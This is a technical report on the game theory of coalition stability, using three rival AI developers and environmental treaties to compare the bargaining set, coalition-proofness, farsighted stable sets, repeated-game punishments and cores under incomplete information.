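- An objection is justified if it has no counter-objection. The bargaining set contains every division to which nobody has a justified objection.

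Suppose A objects against C by offering B an amount *b* and keeping 6 − *b*. Both must get more than 2, so *b* lies between 2 and 4. C can offer B the same *b* and keep 6 − *b*, which is more than the 2 it gets from the agreement. Any other developer that a pair tries to exclude can respond the same way. The equal split is therefore in the bargaining set even though the core is empty.

No other division of the 6 among the three passes the test. For example, if A, B and C receive 1, 2 and 3, A can offer B 4.4 and keep 1.6. C could match that offer only by accepting 1.6 instead of 3, so A's objection is justified.

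The same reasoning works for unequal developers. A game from *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) has three players, here called weak, middle and strong. Together, the weak and middle players can earn 20, the weak and strong players 30, and the middle and strong players 40. All three together can earn 42. Suppose they have agreed to give 8 to the weak player, 10 to the middle player and 24 to the strong player.

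The strong player can object against the weak one by offering the middle player 12 and keeping 28. The weak player can match the 12 and still have 8. But if the strong player offers 14 and keeps 26, matching it would leave the weak player only 6, so this objection is justified. No objection is justified when the weak player gets 4, the middle player 14 and the strong player 24. Each pair could gain 2 by leaving, but the excluded player can always match the offer. The core of this game is also empty, because the total would have to be at least 45 for any division to prevent every pair from blocking.

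*Cooperative games with uncertainty* (2026) notes that the bargaining set always contains at least one division and that it contains the whole core. It may be too permissive, because C's counter-offer counts even if A could immediately outbid it. *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games* (2026) describes a stricter version, the consistent bargaining set, in which a counter-objection counts only if it can withstand further replies.

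### When only the defectors can defect again

Bernheim and colleagues count only the replies that come from inside the defecting group. Their definition, which Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, restate, starts with single players and works up to larger groups:

1. Any departure that a single player can make is self-enforcing.
2. A departure by a larger group is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it can gain from a further self-enforcing departure.
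3. An agreement is coalition-proof if no group, including the group of all players, has a self-enforcing departure that makes every member better off.

The definition relaxes Aumann's older strong Nash equilibrium, which rules out an agreement if any group could gain by departing from it, even through a plan its members would immediately break. Moreno and Wooders illustrate the difference with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the first table of this report, two developers that both break the agreement get 1 each but could get 3 each by both keeping it, so mutual breaking is not a strong Nash equilibrium. However, either developer would then break the agreement again to get 5. The joint move is therefore not self-enforcing, and mutual breaking is coalition-proof. Here the fear of further defection keeps the developers from cooperating.

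The pact between A and B has no such weakness. Suppose each of the three developers names a pact and its terms, and a pact takes effect only if all its members name it. All three have named the equal split, but A and B then secretly agree to name a two-member pact that gives each of them 3. If either backs out alone, it gets 0, so their defection is self-enforcing and the equal split is not coalition-proof. C would outbid A, but its offer does not count because C is outside the group.

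No other arrangement in this game is coalition-proof either, because some pair can always do better. Moreno and Wooders show that some games of this kind do have a coalition-proof equilibrium if players can coordinate their random choices. In their three-player version of matching pennies, two players win only if all three coins match. The game has no coalition-proof equilibrium when each player randomizes separately, but it has one when those two players can use a single coin toss to choose the same face. But *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) proves that three players who divide five coins by majority vote have no coalition-proof solution even if they can correlate their votes.

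Excluding outsiders is partly a mathematical convenience. Dutta and Vohra (2015), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, note that it makes a step-by-step definition possible, because each defecting group is part of the previous one, so the chain has to end. It also fits some real situations. If A and B sign a secret deal and C learns of it only after they have acted, C cannot bid for either of them. The bargaining set is a better guide when C hears of the deal in time to make a rival offer.

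### Looking to the end of the chain

A third approach lets anyone reply, any number of times. It grew out of the stable set, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in 1944. Under their definition, an outcome can count as stable even if a coalition can block it, as long as another coalition would then overturn the result. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, recount Harsanyi's 1974 objection that the first coalition may want the second to move, and may have moved only to provoke it. A farsighted coalition therefore compares its present position with the outcome at the end of the chain of moves.

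One outcome farsightedly dominates another if a sequence of moves leads from the second to the first and every coalition that moves prefers the final outcome to the one it leaves. A set of outcomes is a farsighted stable set if no outcome in the set farsightedly dominates another in the set, and every outcome outside the set is farsightedly dominated by one inside it.

Ray and Vohra analyze the same game as the three-developer example, except that the developers share 1 instead of 6. Scaled up to 6, their stable set contains the three outcomes in which two developers get 3 each and the third gets 0. It excludes the equal split because any pair can move directly to one of those outcomes.

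C can still offer B 3.5 and keep 2.5 for itself. But B can foresee that A, with 0, and C, with 2.5, would then both gain by forming a pact at 3 each, which would leave B with nothing. B therefore refuses, and the chain stops at the pact of two. The fear of a counter-deviation deters defection from that pact but does not protect the original agreement of three.

This prediction depends on what a coalition can impose on outsiders. Harsanyi's original version let a coalition that moved decide how the remaining players shared their earnings. Under that rule, the equal split would be stable by itself. Suppose A and B have a pact that gives them 3 each. C could act alone and reassign all 6 to A. B, now with 0, could reassign all 6 to C. A and B, both with 0, could then jointly restore the equal split. Every mover ends with more than it had when it moved, but the first two steps are absurd, because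 a developer that earns nothing alone has no power to redistribute its rivals' earnings. Ray and Vohra removed this power, which eliminated the chains of moves that lead back to the equal split.

Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* (1994) also studies coalitions that act publicly, cannot bind themselves and foresee reactions any number of steps ahead, but its solution is more cautious. A group refrains from a move if it might lead to even one stable outcome that leaves some member no better off. The outcomes that can be stable under this rule form the largest consistent set, which in the three-developer game contains every possible division of the 6. For example, A and B may stay in the equal split because C might lure one of them away after they left.

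Béal, Durieu and Solal (2007) prove in *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* that the largest consistent set is never empty in games where players can divide their joint earnings freely. But a test that every division passes does not help predict which agreement will last. The table compares the results for two outcomes of the example.

| Test | Replies that count | All three take 2 each | Two take 3 each |
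|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | None, and only single players depart | Holds | Holds |
| Core | None | Fails | Fails |
| Bargaining set | One offer by the player objected against | Holds | Fails |
| Coalition-proofness | Further departures within the defecting group | Fails | Fails |
| Farsighted stable set | Any, and the group hopes for the best | Fails | Holds |
| Largest consistent set | Any, and the group fears the worst | Holds | Holds |

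### Whether the answer is believable

The last two rows differ only in what a defecting group expects. Dutta and Vohra use two small games to show that optimistic and pessimistic expectations can both mislead. In each game, player 1 starts with a payoff of 1 and can either stay there or move. If player 1 moves, player 2 chooses between two final outcomes.

| | Player 2's first option | Player 2's second option | What player 1 should do |
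|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 10 for player 1, 10 for player 2 | 1 for player 1, 20 for player 2 | Stay |
| Game 2 | 10 for player 1, 20 for player 2 | 1 for player 1, 10 for player 2 | Move |

Player 2 will take the 20 in either game. In the first game, player 1 would end up with 1 again and has no reason to move, but the farsighted stable set predicts a move because there is an outcome where player 1 gets 10. In the second, player 1 would get 10 by moving, but staying is stable under the largest consistent set because player 2 could conceivably choose the worse option.

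Dutta and Vohra's remedy requires every coalition to make its best available move and all players to share the same expectation of what will follow. The earlier condition that retaliation deters only if the others would want to carry it out now applies to groups as well. In *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, Ray and Vohra (2019) took up the same problem in their own earlier definition. The theory is still unsettled. In *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, Newton (2020) found a counterexample to a lemma behind Ray and Vohra's main theorem and added a condition under which the lemma holds.

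A farsighted stable set may also fail to exist. Ray and Vohra give a three-player game about sharing a room that has none, and Dutta and Vohra's stricter definition has no solution there either. *Matching markets with farsighted couples* (2023) describes a weaker set that always exists, in which a deviation is deterred if a later one would leave the first deviators worse off. But in that paper's example, three different sets meet the weaker definition.

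A real developer left out of a deal could also respond by racing harder instead of making a counter-offer. The three-developer example leaves this out, because a pair earns 6 whatever the excluded developer does. If C's racing cut the pair's earnings to less than 4, A and B could not both get more than 2, and they would have no reason to leave. They would still have to believe that C would race, and the threat would be weak if racing would also hurt C once they had gone. *Dynamically Stable Matching* (2019) summarizes an earlier theory of Ray and Vohra's in which a departing group expects the outsiders to reach a binding agreement among themselves. Under that theory, A and B would predict C's response from what C gains by it, not from how much damage it could do.

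### Gains made before the answer arrives

None of the definitions so far includes time. In farsighted stability, only the final outcome matters, not what a defector earns along the way. Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that this can reverse the usual prediction. When each player either cooperates or defects and joint moves are possible, mutual cooperation is the only farsightedly stable outcome of the prisoner's dilemma. A player has no reason to defect because it expects the other to defect too, and then both to return to cooperation.

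That reasoning works for negotiators who revise their positions before anyone acts, but not for a developer that trains a stronger model for six months before its rival responds, because the developer keeps what it gained.

*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) considers group departures when players interact repeatedly. In its theory, a group can agree to depart from a plan together in the current period but cannot commit its members to anything later. A plan is stable if no group can gain by departing at any point, including during a punishment.

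They illustrate it with three people, two of whom can share a room each month. Ann and Bella share, which gives Bella 2 a month. Bella would get 3 from sharing with Carol, who would also prefer that. Under the plan, if Bella and Carol move in together, Ann and Carol share from the next month on, and Bella gets 1 a month for living alone. Bella stays with Ann if (1 − δ)3 + δ ≤ 2, or δ ≥ 0.5. Carol's wish to defect does not matter, because she cannot do it without Bella.

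The same idea can protect the equal split among the three developers if everyone can see how a defecting pair divides its earnings. Suppose the developers adopt the following plan.

1. They take 2 each until a pair defects.
2. The member of the pair that took the smaller share becomes the scapegoat. If the pair divided the 6 equally, the plan names one of the two in advance.
3. From the next period on, the other defector and the developer they excluded work together for 3 each, and the scapegoat gets 0.

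The scapegoat gets at most 3 once and nothing afterwards, an average of 3(1 − δ), which is no better than 2 if the discount factor δ is at least one third. The punishment also has to last, even though the scapegoat has nothing to lose and may offer one of the other two the entire 6 to break up their partnership. Under the plan, a developer that accepts this offer becomes the next scapegoat. It then averages 6(1 − δ), which is no better than 3 if δ is at least 0.5. The whole plan therefore holds when δ is at least 0.5, although the core of the one-period game is empty.

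Ali and Liu prove a general version of this result. If players are patient enough and no two of them have identical interests, deterring groups is no harder than deterring individuals, because one unwilling member is enough to stop a group. The method fails against members whose interests coincide completely, as A's and B's would if they merged, because neither could be turned against the other.

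Their theory also weakens the grim trigger from the previous section. Under that rule, both developers race forever after a defection and get 1 each. But they could agree to return to 3 each, and both would prefer that. If they expect to forgive each other, the threat of punishment no longer deters defection. Ali and Liu show that any rule that always treats the players of a prisoner's dilemma identically has this flaw.

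An unequal punishment can avoid this problem. Suppose the defector has to keep the agreement for one period while its rival races, after which both return to the agreement. The rival gets 5, so it has no wish to cancel the punishment. The defector accepts the punishment because refusing would only postpone it. Defecting then yields 5 followed by 0, instead of 3 followed by 3, so the plan holds if 5 ≤ 3 + 3δ, which requires δ ≥ 0.67, compared with 0.5 for the grim trigger.

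Secret payments are a more serious problem. Ali and Liu describe a firm that buys goods worth 10 in total from two suppliers, either of which could meet all its needs. In the core, the firm keeps the whole 10. With repeated dealings and visible payments, a division of 4 for the firm and 3 for each supplier can last at δ = 2/3. If the firm can secretly pay a supplier when the two of them defect, only the core outcome can last, even though everyone can see that they defected. The others cannot tell which of the two to punish, and the member that gains more can compensate the one that expects to suffer.

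The effect is even stronger in the three-developer game, where the core is empty. By Ali and Liu's result, any pair that can make secret payments must receive at least 6, the amount it could secure as a single party. If all three pairs can make such payments, the agreement would again need to be worth 9, so no plan can hold, however patient the developers are. Computing time or a favourable research contract could serve as payment instead of cash.

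Delay weakens even a plan with visible payments, because it raises the threshold for the scapegoat plan as it did for the grim trigger. If two developers can turn their joint lead into a decisive one before the third responds, no later period remains in which to leave one of them out. The three are then playing the one-period game, in which every pair gains by breaking the equal split.

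## Group defection when the parties know different things

In the previous section, A and B both knew exactly what they would gain by leaving a pact. Rival developers often cannot know this, because the value of a joint project depends on what each of them brings to it. Suppose A has trained a model but not released it. A knows whether the model is strong or weak, while B thinks the two are equally likely. The table shows what each would get if both stayed in a pacing agreement with other developers, and if the two left it for a joint project.

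| | A stays | A leaves | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's model is strong | 4 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| A's model is weak | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The project is worth 4 to B on average, so B stays. If A could prove that its model is strong, B would expect 8 and both would leave, so verified disclosure would break a pact that had held because B didn't know this. An unverified claim would not persuade B, because A gains from the project even with a weak model and would say its model was strong either way.

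The ordinary core tests whether a coalition can do better on its own. When members have private knowledge, the test must also specify when the members judge what is better and how much they can credibly tell each other.

### Before and after A knows its own strength

Game theorists distinguish three stages: *ex ante*, before any party knows its own type; *interim*, when each party knows only its own type; and *ex post*, when all types are public. Ex post, the ordinary core applies, and the pair leaves only if A's model is strong. Dutta and Vohra (2003) point out in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core* that the question of what members may share does not arise ex ante, because nobody has private knowledge yet. The difficulty arises at the interim stage, when types are still private.

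The result can depend on whether A has tested its model when the offer is made. Suppose A offers B 1.25 to join the project. Before the test, A expects 3 from the pact and 4.5 from the project, so it would expect 3.25 after the payment. B would expect 5.25 instead of 5, and both would sign. After the test, the same offer fails. A strong A would be left with 3.75, which is less than the 4 it gets from the pact, so only a weak A would still pay, and B would end up with 1.25. No other payment works after the test, because B needs more than 1 to join and a strong A would lose by paying more than 1. The pact is therefore safer after A has learned its strength than before.

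In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, Crawford (1985) studied how private information and the timing of commitment together limit what contracts can achieve. Like most of this literature, the example assumes that A and B can bind each other to their own deal, perhaps through a commercial contract, even though nobody enforces the pact they are leaving.

The date when the parties carry out a deal also matters. Askoura (2019), in *An interim core for normal form games and exchange economies*, separates the date of negotiation from the date of action and lets a plan depend on anything the parties will know when they act. If the strength of A's model will be public before the two developers divide the proceeds, a contract they sign now can make the split depend on it.

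### Sharing nothing or sharing everything

Wilson's *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy* (1978) defined two versions of the core for the interim stage, based on opposite assumptions about communication.

In the coarse core, members of a coalition share no private information. They can block an outcome only if every type allowed by some event gains, and that event must be common knowledge among them, meaning that they all know it has occurred, all know that they all know it, and so on. Since B cannot rule out a weak model, the only event that is common knowledge between A and B includes both possibilities. B then expects 4, so the pair cannot block and the pact is in the coarse core. An outsider who knew the odds but had never seen A's model could confirm this, because the test uses no private information.

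In the fine core, members may pool whatever they know. A and B can defect together when the model is strong, which gives A 5 instead of 4 and B 8 instead of 5, so the pact is outside the fine core. Pooling lets members block over more events, so every outcome in the fine core is also in the coarse core.

Wilson assumed that all private information could be checked by the time anyone enforced a contract. Under that assumption, A does not need to prove anything when it makes the offer, because it can promise to pay B 3 if the model turns out to be weak. A weak A would then get 1 from the project, less than the 2 it gets from the pact, so it would not make the promise. A strong A would make the promise because it would never have to pay, and B could believe the claim at once.

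Free communication can also destroy arrangements that everyone values beforehand. Wilson observed that restricting communication preserves opportunities for insurance, and an example from Dutta and Vohra shows why. Three parties each own one unit of a good. In each of three equally likely situations, one party learns the situation and keeps its unit. One of the other two has a special need that makes each unit worth 1.5 to it, and under the arrangement the remaining party gives it their unit. A party that has not learned the situation expects 1.5 from this arrangement, rather than the 1.25 it expects from keeping its own unit.

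The informed party knows who is about to give up a unit. It can propose to that party that the two of them leave and divide their two units almost equally, with slightly more for itself. If the claim is true, both gain, so the arrangement is not in the fine core. The fine core of this example is empty. But the proposer would also gain by telling the same story when the listener was about to receive two units, so the listener has no reason to believe it. Dutta and Vohra conclude that the coarse core is the more reasonable guide here.

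### When nobody can check a claim

If the strength of A's model will never become public, any deal that depends on it has to rely on what A reports. A deal is incentive compatible if every type does at least as well by reporting truthfully as by posing as another type.

Suppose A and B plan to leave if A reports a strong model and to stay otherwise. B could try to buy honesty by paying A an amount *s* after a report of strength and *w* after a report of weakness. For both types to be honest, the payments must satisfy

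5 + *s* ≥ 4 + *w* and 2 + *w* ≥ 4 + *s*.

Adding the two conditions gives 7 ≥ 8, so no payments work, including negative ones. A weak A gains 2 by leaving and a strong A gains only 1, so any payments that persuade a weak A to stay also persuade a strong A to stay.

Vohra (1997), in *Incomplete Information, Incentive Compatibility and the Core*, added truth-telling constraints of this kind to the coarse core. These constraints rule out some defections, which by itself would make stability easier, but they also rule out some agreements, because the full group has to rely on its members' reports too. Vohra's main result is that the incentive compatible core can be empty.

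Adding the same constraints to the fine core does not solve the problem of the bare claim. If A and B agree to act only when the model is strong, the deal covers only one type of A, so A has no other type within it to imitate. The constraint then holds automatically, even though a weak A would want to join. The fine core also needs a condition on the types that the deal is supposed to exclude.

### What an offer reveals

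Dutta and Vohra supply that condition in their credible core. They treat a party's claim about its type as credible if the party would prefer the new deal only when the claim is true. B can therefore judge A's claim by asking who would want the deal on offer. A coalition has a credible objection to an agreement if it can find a deal and a set of claimed types such that

1. every claimed type of every member gains, given what the others' claims imply;
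2. no type that the claims exclude would gain by joining under a false claim;
3. no claimed type would gain by posing as another.

The credible core contains every incentive-compatible agreement to which no coalition has a credible objection. The project as it stands fails the second condition because a weak A would get 4 from it instead of 2, so the pact is safe from it.

Different terms could change that. Suppose the project starts with a demanding engineering task that would lower A's payoff by 0.5 if its model is strong and by 3 if it is weak. A strong A gets 4.5 by leaving and still prefers that to 4. A weak A gets 1 and prefers to stay. The task separates the types because it lowers a weak developer's payoff much more than a strong one's. B can infer from A's willingness to do the task that A's model is strong, and both leave without any disclosure. An entry fee would not work, because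 the fee would have to be at least 2 to keep a weak A out, and a strong A would pay no more than 1.

In an example from Dutta and Vohra, a party offers to trade half a unit of a good that it owns only in one situation. The wrong type doesn't have the good and so cannot take part, which means that the offer reveals the situation.

The credible core contains the incentive compatible fine core and lies within the incentive compatible coarse core. With the task, the pact is no longer in the credible core. It is still in the coarse core because a weak A would lose by leaving.

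### Voting on a defection

*Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games* (Serrano and Vohra, 2005) derives these notions from a model of how members would decide. The members of a coalition vote simultaneously on whether to replace the current agreement with another deal, which none of them proposed. The deal takes effect only if the vote is unanimous. A member's vote therefore matters only when all the others vote yes, so each member should vote as if all the others had voted yes.

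In the version with the task, only a strong A votes yes. B's vote matters only in that case, so B compares 8 with 5 and votes yes too. Without the task, A votes yes however strong its model is, so B learns nothing from A's vote and votes no because it expects 4.

Serrano and Vohra call an agreement resilient if no such vote has an equilibrium in which a coalition might replace it. They prove that the resilient agreements are exactly those in the fine core if types eventually become public, and exactly those in the credible core if they do not. Both results hold whether members report their types before or after voting. This strongly supports both notions, because each is right under a different assumption about what people can check.

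A mediator can make defection easier. Suppose members report their types to the mediator in confidence, and the mediator decides whether to call a vote. In one of Serrano and Vohra's examples, this breaks an agreement that survives every ordinary vote. There are two members with two possible types each. In one of the four combinations, the agreement gives both members 5, and neither would leave. They could gain by leaving in the other three, but members who vote independently cannot single out exactly those three. The mediator can, by calling a vote only in those cases. One type of each member learns the partner's type from the call and gets 1.0945 by leaving instead of 1.09 by staying. The other type learns nothing from the call but gets 0.9475 on average by leaving instead of 0.925.

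### Durable rules

The voting model builds on Holmstrom and Myerson's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (1983), which found that the members of a group may unanimously reject a rule that is efficient given the truth-telling constraints. Such a rule is efficient because no alternative would benefit every possible type. But an alternative may hurt only types that no member actually is, in which case every member can prefer it.

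Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can resist unanimous rejection. Serrano and Vohra explain that a rule is durable if the vote on each alternative has at least one equilibrium in which the alternative always fails. Everyone voting no is always a trivial equilibrium, because no single vote could change the result, so Holmstrom and Myerson restrict which equilibria count. They prove that some rule is both efficient and durable.

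Resilience is stricter than durability because it requires that no equilibrium lets the alternative pass. Serrano and Vohra point to an inefficient rule in the 1983 paper that is durable only because the members can reject a better alternative in one equilibrium, even though they all accept it in another. Members who can talk beforehand should be able to find the equilibrium in which they accept, so resilience is the better test for developers who plan their exit together. However, a resilient agreement may not exist.

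### Who makes the offer

Real defections usually begin with one party's proposal, which the voting model leaves out. Kamishiro, Vohra and Serrano (2022), in *Signaling, Screening, and Core Stability*, let any member propose a deal to a coalition, whose other members reply in turn. If anyone refuses, the existing agreement stands. An offer can reveal information about the proposer, if only some of its types would make it (signaling), and about the other members, if only some of their types would accept it (screening).

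If A proposes the project with the task from the earlier example and B had not expected an offer, B has to decide how to interpret it. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives no answer when B had assigned the offer a probability of zero. B may take any offer from A as a sign of a weak model and refuse it. A then has nothing to gain by proposing the project, so the pact survives.

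If B makes the same proposal, its suspicions about A do not matter. A accepts if it is strong, which gives B 8, and refuses if it is weak, which leaves B with the 5 it already had. B risks nothing by asking, so the pact breaks, even though A, the informed party, could not have broken it with the same proposal.

The sequential core excludes an agreement if some member has a proposal that would succeed whatever the others concluded about the proposer. Roughly, every agreement in the core can survive in equilibrium. Kamishiro and colleagues prove that when only pairs can usefully defect, no agreement outside the core can survive unchanged. For larger coalitions, they give only upper and lower bounds on which agreements survive.

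A proposer also has to consider what acceptance would reveal about the other party. In another of their examples, three partners get one third each. One considers offering another a deal whose payoffs depend on the other partner's type. With one type, the proposer would get 0.9. With the other, the partner would get 0.9 and the proposer nothing. If the two types are equally likely, the deal seems to be worth 0.45 to the proposer. But the partner would accept only if it is the type that gets 0.9, so the proposer would end up with nothing.

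### Whether any agreement is stable

Allen and Yannelis write in *Differential Information Economies* that economists long viewed Wilson's approach as a dead end because both of his cores had problems with existence and truth-telling. The coarse core exists under standard assumptions if types become public later, but Askoura notes that critics found the proof incoherent because it has the full group share all its information while smaller coalitions share none.

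The table lists some results that Dutta and Vohra report or prove, along with the existence result for durable rules. "With money" means that parties can make payments that are worth the same to everyone.

| Notion | A stable outcome exists | None may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Fine core, types public later | With money, if the ordinary core is never empty once types are known | With three parties |
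| Incentive compatible coarse core | With two parties, or if the others' combined knowledge reveals each party's type | With three parties |
| Incentive compatible fine core | With money, if some truthful outcome is always in the ordinary core | With two parties |
| Credible core | With money and one informed party out of two, or in many single-item auctions | With three parties |
| Efficient durable rule | Always, in the setting that Holmstrom and Myerson study | |

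Agreeing before the parties learn their private information does not guarantee a stable agreement. *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects* (Forges, Mertens and Vohra, 2001) finds that payments between the parties almost always make a stable outcome possible at this ex ante stage, but it also constructs an ordinary-looking economy that has no stable outcome.

Most of these theorems describe parties that trade goods, where a coalition's earnings do not depend on what outsiders do. They therefore leave out rivals who race harder in response. Information rules also cannot make the core non-empty if it is empty even under full knowledge, as in the three-developer game.

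*Correlated equilibria, incomplete information and coalitional deviations* comes closer to the choice between keeping and breaking a pact. It extends coalition-proofness to groups that form after each player receives a private recommendation about how to act, and whose members credibly share those recommendations. A coalition-proof outcome may not exist, even with two players. But one always exists if each player has two actions and the game has positive externalities, meaning roughly that each player benefits when others choose the higher action. The one-period prisoner's dilemma between developers meets these conditions, but its coalition-proof outcome is still for both to race.

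### What the disagreement turns on

The choice between the fine and credible cores depends on whether anyone can eventually check a party's type and penalize a false claim. The case for the coarse core is harder to settle because it depends on how people interpret an unexpected offer.

Kamishiro and colleagues show, for types that eventually become public, how the agreements that survive depend on what members infer from a surprise proposal. If members keep their original beliefs, every surviving agreement is in the coarse core. If they ask which types would gain from the proposal and update on the answer, every surviving agreement is in the fine core. If they may believe anything, pessimistic beliefs can sustain very bad agreements. In one example, two parties keep an arrangement even though it is common knowledge that another would make every type of both parties better off, because each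 assumes the worst about a partner who suggests the change.

Suppose A proposes the project with the task. If B keeps its original beliefs, it expects 4 and stays in the pact. If B considers why A would accept such a costly task, it concludes that the model is strong, expects 8 and leaves. The second way of reasoning is better, provided B knows what the task would cost each type of A. If B is wrong about those costs and a weak A could do the task for 1, the same inference would lead B to give up 5 for a project that might be worth nothing.

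## How the number of parties changes the prediction

Models differ on whether an agreement among many parties will last. In the best-known models of environmental treaties, so many parties leave or never sign that only a few members remain, however many could have joined. In a rival theory, all the parties can remain members. Both conclusions can follow from the same costs and benefits, because the theories make different assumptions about how the other parties respond when one leaves.

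### Members and outsiders

The pessimistic result rests on a stability test devised for cartels in *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). A cartel is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining, assuming in both cases that nobody else joins or leaves. It is stable if it meets both conditions.

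Cartel members hold back their output to raise the price. Outsiders sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they always earn more than members. In one example, with profits scaled so that each of ten firms would earn 125 under full competition, members of a three-firm cartel earn 127.9 each and outsiders earn 130.8. A member stays because the price would fall if it left, and it would earn only 127.5. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would earn 130.2, slightly less than it earns outside. In a cartel of all ten, each firm would earn 166.7, but the first to leave would earn 196.5.

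In this example, the stable cartel has three members in any industry of four or more firms. The general theorem of d'Aspremont and colleagues establishes only that any finite number of identical firms has a stable cartel, not how large that cartel is.

### Why only three parties restrain themselves

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) applies this kind of reasoning to treaties and concludes that treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) uses a very simple version. Each party either restrains itself or does not. A party that restrains itself loses *c*, and every party, itself included, gains *b*. Since *c* is greater than *b*, no party restrains itself alone, although all would gain if everyone did. The parties first decide whether to sign. The signatories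 then do whatever is best for them as a group, and the outsiders never restrain themselves.

Suppose *c* is 5 and *b* is 2, so that *c*/*b* is 2.5.

1. Two members would get 4 each for a cost of 5, so a pact of two does nothing.
2. Three members get 6 each for a cost of 5, a net gain of 1. Every outsider gets 6 for free.
3. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop restraining themselves and the leaver gets 0 instead of 1. The pact is internally stable.
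4. A fourth member would get 8 − 5 = 3, but it gets 6 by staying out, because the other three carry on without it. The pact is externally stable.

The stable membership is the smallest whole number that is at least *c*/*b*. It does not depend on the total number of parties, so three join whether there are ten parties or a hundred. Those three achieve 30 percent of the possible gain when there are ten parties and 3 percent when there are a hundred. If there are only three parties, the model predicts that all of them join.

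A party that leaves gains *c* but loses *b* for each party that stops restraining itself as a result, including itself. It therefore stays only if its exit would lead at least *c*/*b* parties, counting itself, to stop restraining themselves. In a pact of three, one exit leads all three to stop, while in a pact of ten whose other members carry on, only the leaver stops.

The model also implies that agreements achieve the least relative to their potential when the stakes are highest. The table keeps the cost at 5 and the number of parties at 10.

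| Benefit *b* | Stable membership | Total gain if all ten restrain | Total gain from the stable pact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 150 | 45 |
| 4.5 | 2 | 400 | 80 |

A higher benefit makes a smaller group willing to act, and once that group is acting, nobody else has a reason to join.

The predicted size of a stable coalition depends on the model's assumptions. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) report in their review, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, that early treaty models typically predicted two or three members, and that a common quadratic version gives at most four. Kolstad and Ulph note, however, that the stable size can be anything from two to all parties if the signatories move first and outsiders adjust to them. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point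 out that the consensus on small coalitions came from examples with particular cost and benefit functions.

*Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies treaty theory to space debris, cites earlier research indicating that unequal costs and benefits among the parties could raise both membership and gains. But Grabisch and colleagues describe a model in which large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that contribute little, so the treaty grows without cutting emissions much. An agreement can also attract more members by asking less of them. In *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021), signatories cooperate only in part, and the agreement can be large and grow over time.

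### If the others dissolve the agreement

Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, replace the assumption that the remaining members keep cooperating. They assume that when a party or group leaves, the others stop cooperating and each does what is best for itself. They call the core under this assumption the gamma-core.

With ten parties and the numbers above, universal restraint gives each party 15. If one leaves and the other nine keep cooperating, the leaver gets 18. If the nine split up, none of them restrains itself and the leaver gets 0. Groups would not gain by leaving either, since even nine parties that left together would get only 13 each. Full cooperation is therefore in the gamma-core, and this would also be true with a hundred parties.

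Chander and Tulkens prove that the gamma-core is not empty for identical countries and for many kinds of unequal ones. Where countries differ, the agreement needs side payments to compensate those that cut pollution for the cost. Each country contributes in proportion to how much a little more pollution would harm it. The proof assumes full information. A country could lower its contribution by hiding how much pollution harms it, a problem Chander and Tulkens acknowledged in later work.

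### Would they really dissolve it?

Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, doubts that the remaining countries would dissolve the agreement after a defection, because they might be expected to do the best they can without the defector. In the example, the nine can still get 13 each by carrying on, and they would lose all of it if they dissolved the agreement.

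Chander and Tulkens (2006), in *Cooperation, Stability and Self-Enforcement in International Environmental Agreements*, argue that whether the remaining members should tolerate an exit depends on who has left. Tolerating it makes sense if the leaver is unimportant. If the leaver matters a great deal, the others do better to threaten to split up, because the threat would drive it back into the agreement. Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defends the theory by arguing that coalitions are farsighted.

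Whether this defence holds depends on the discount factor, δ. Suppose the nine dissolve the agreement for one period, after which the tenth party gives in and all ten restrain themselves again. The nine get 0 for that period and 15 in each later one, instead of 13 in every period, so dissolving the agreement is worthwhile only if 15δ ≥ 13. The following table gives the results of the same calculation for other numbers of parties.

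| Parties | A remaining member's payoff if the rest carry on | Its payoff if the leaver comes back | Least discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 13 | 15 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 193 | 195 | 0.99 |

Four parties have good reason to carry out the threat, but a hundred have almost none, because one missing member hardly affects them. Even this comparison overstates the incentive to carry out the threat, since it assumes that the leaver returns after a single period. A leaver will stay out longer if it expects the others to relent first, and that expectation may be correct.

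Experience with large treaties favours Kolstad's view. Grabisch and colleagues mention that Canada pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol and that the United States left the Paris Agreement. The remaining countries did not disband either treaty. But both treaties had well over a hundred parties, so they are poor evidence about a pact of four.

In farsighted versions of the treaty model, a country that is thinking of leaving works out who would leave next. Grabisch and colleagues place these versions between the two theories. Suppose that parties leave one at a time, with costs and benefits as before. A pact of three is stable. A member of a pact of five gets 5, but if it leaves, another member will follow, and it ends up outside a pact of three with 6. A member of a pact of six stays because it gets 7, more than the 6 it would end up with by leaving. The next stable size is nine, where a member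 gets 13 and would end up with 12 if it left.

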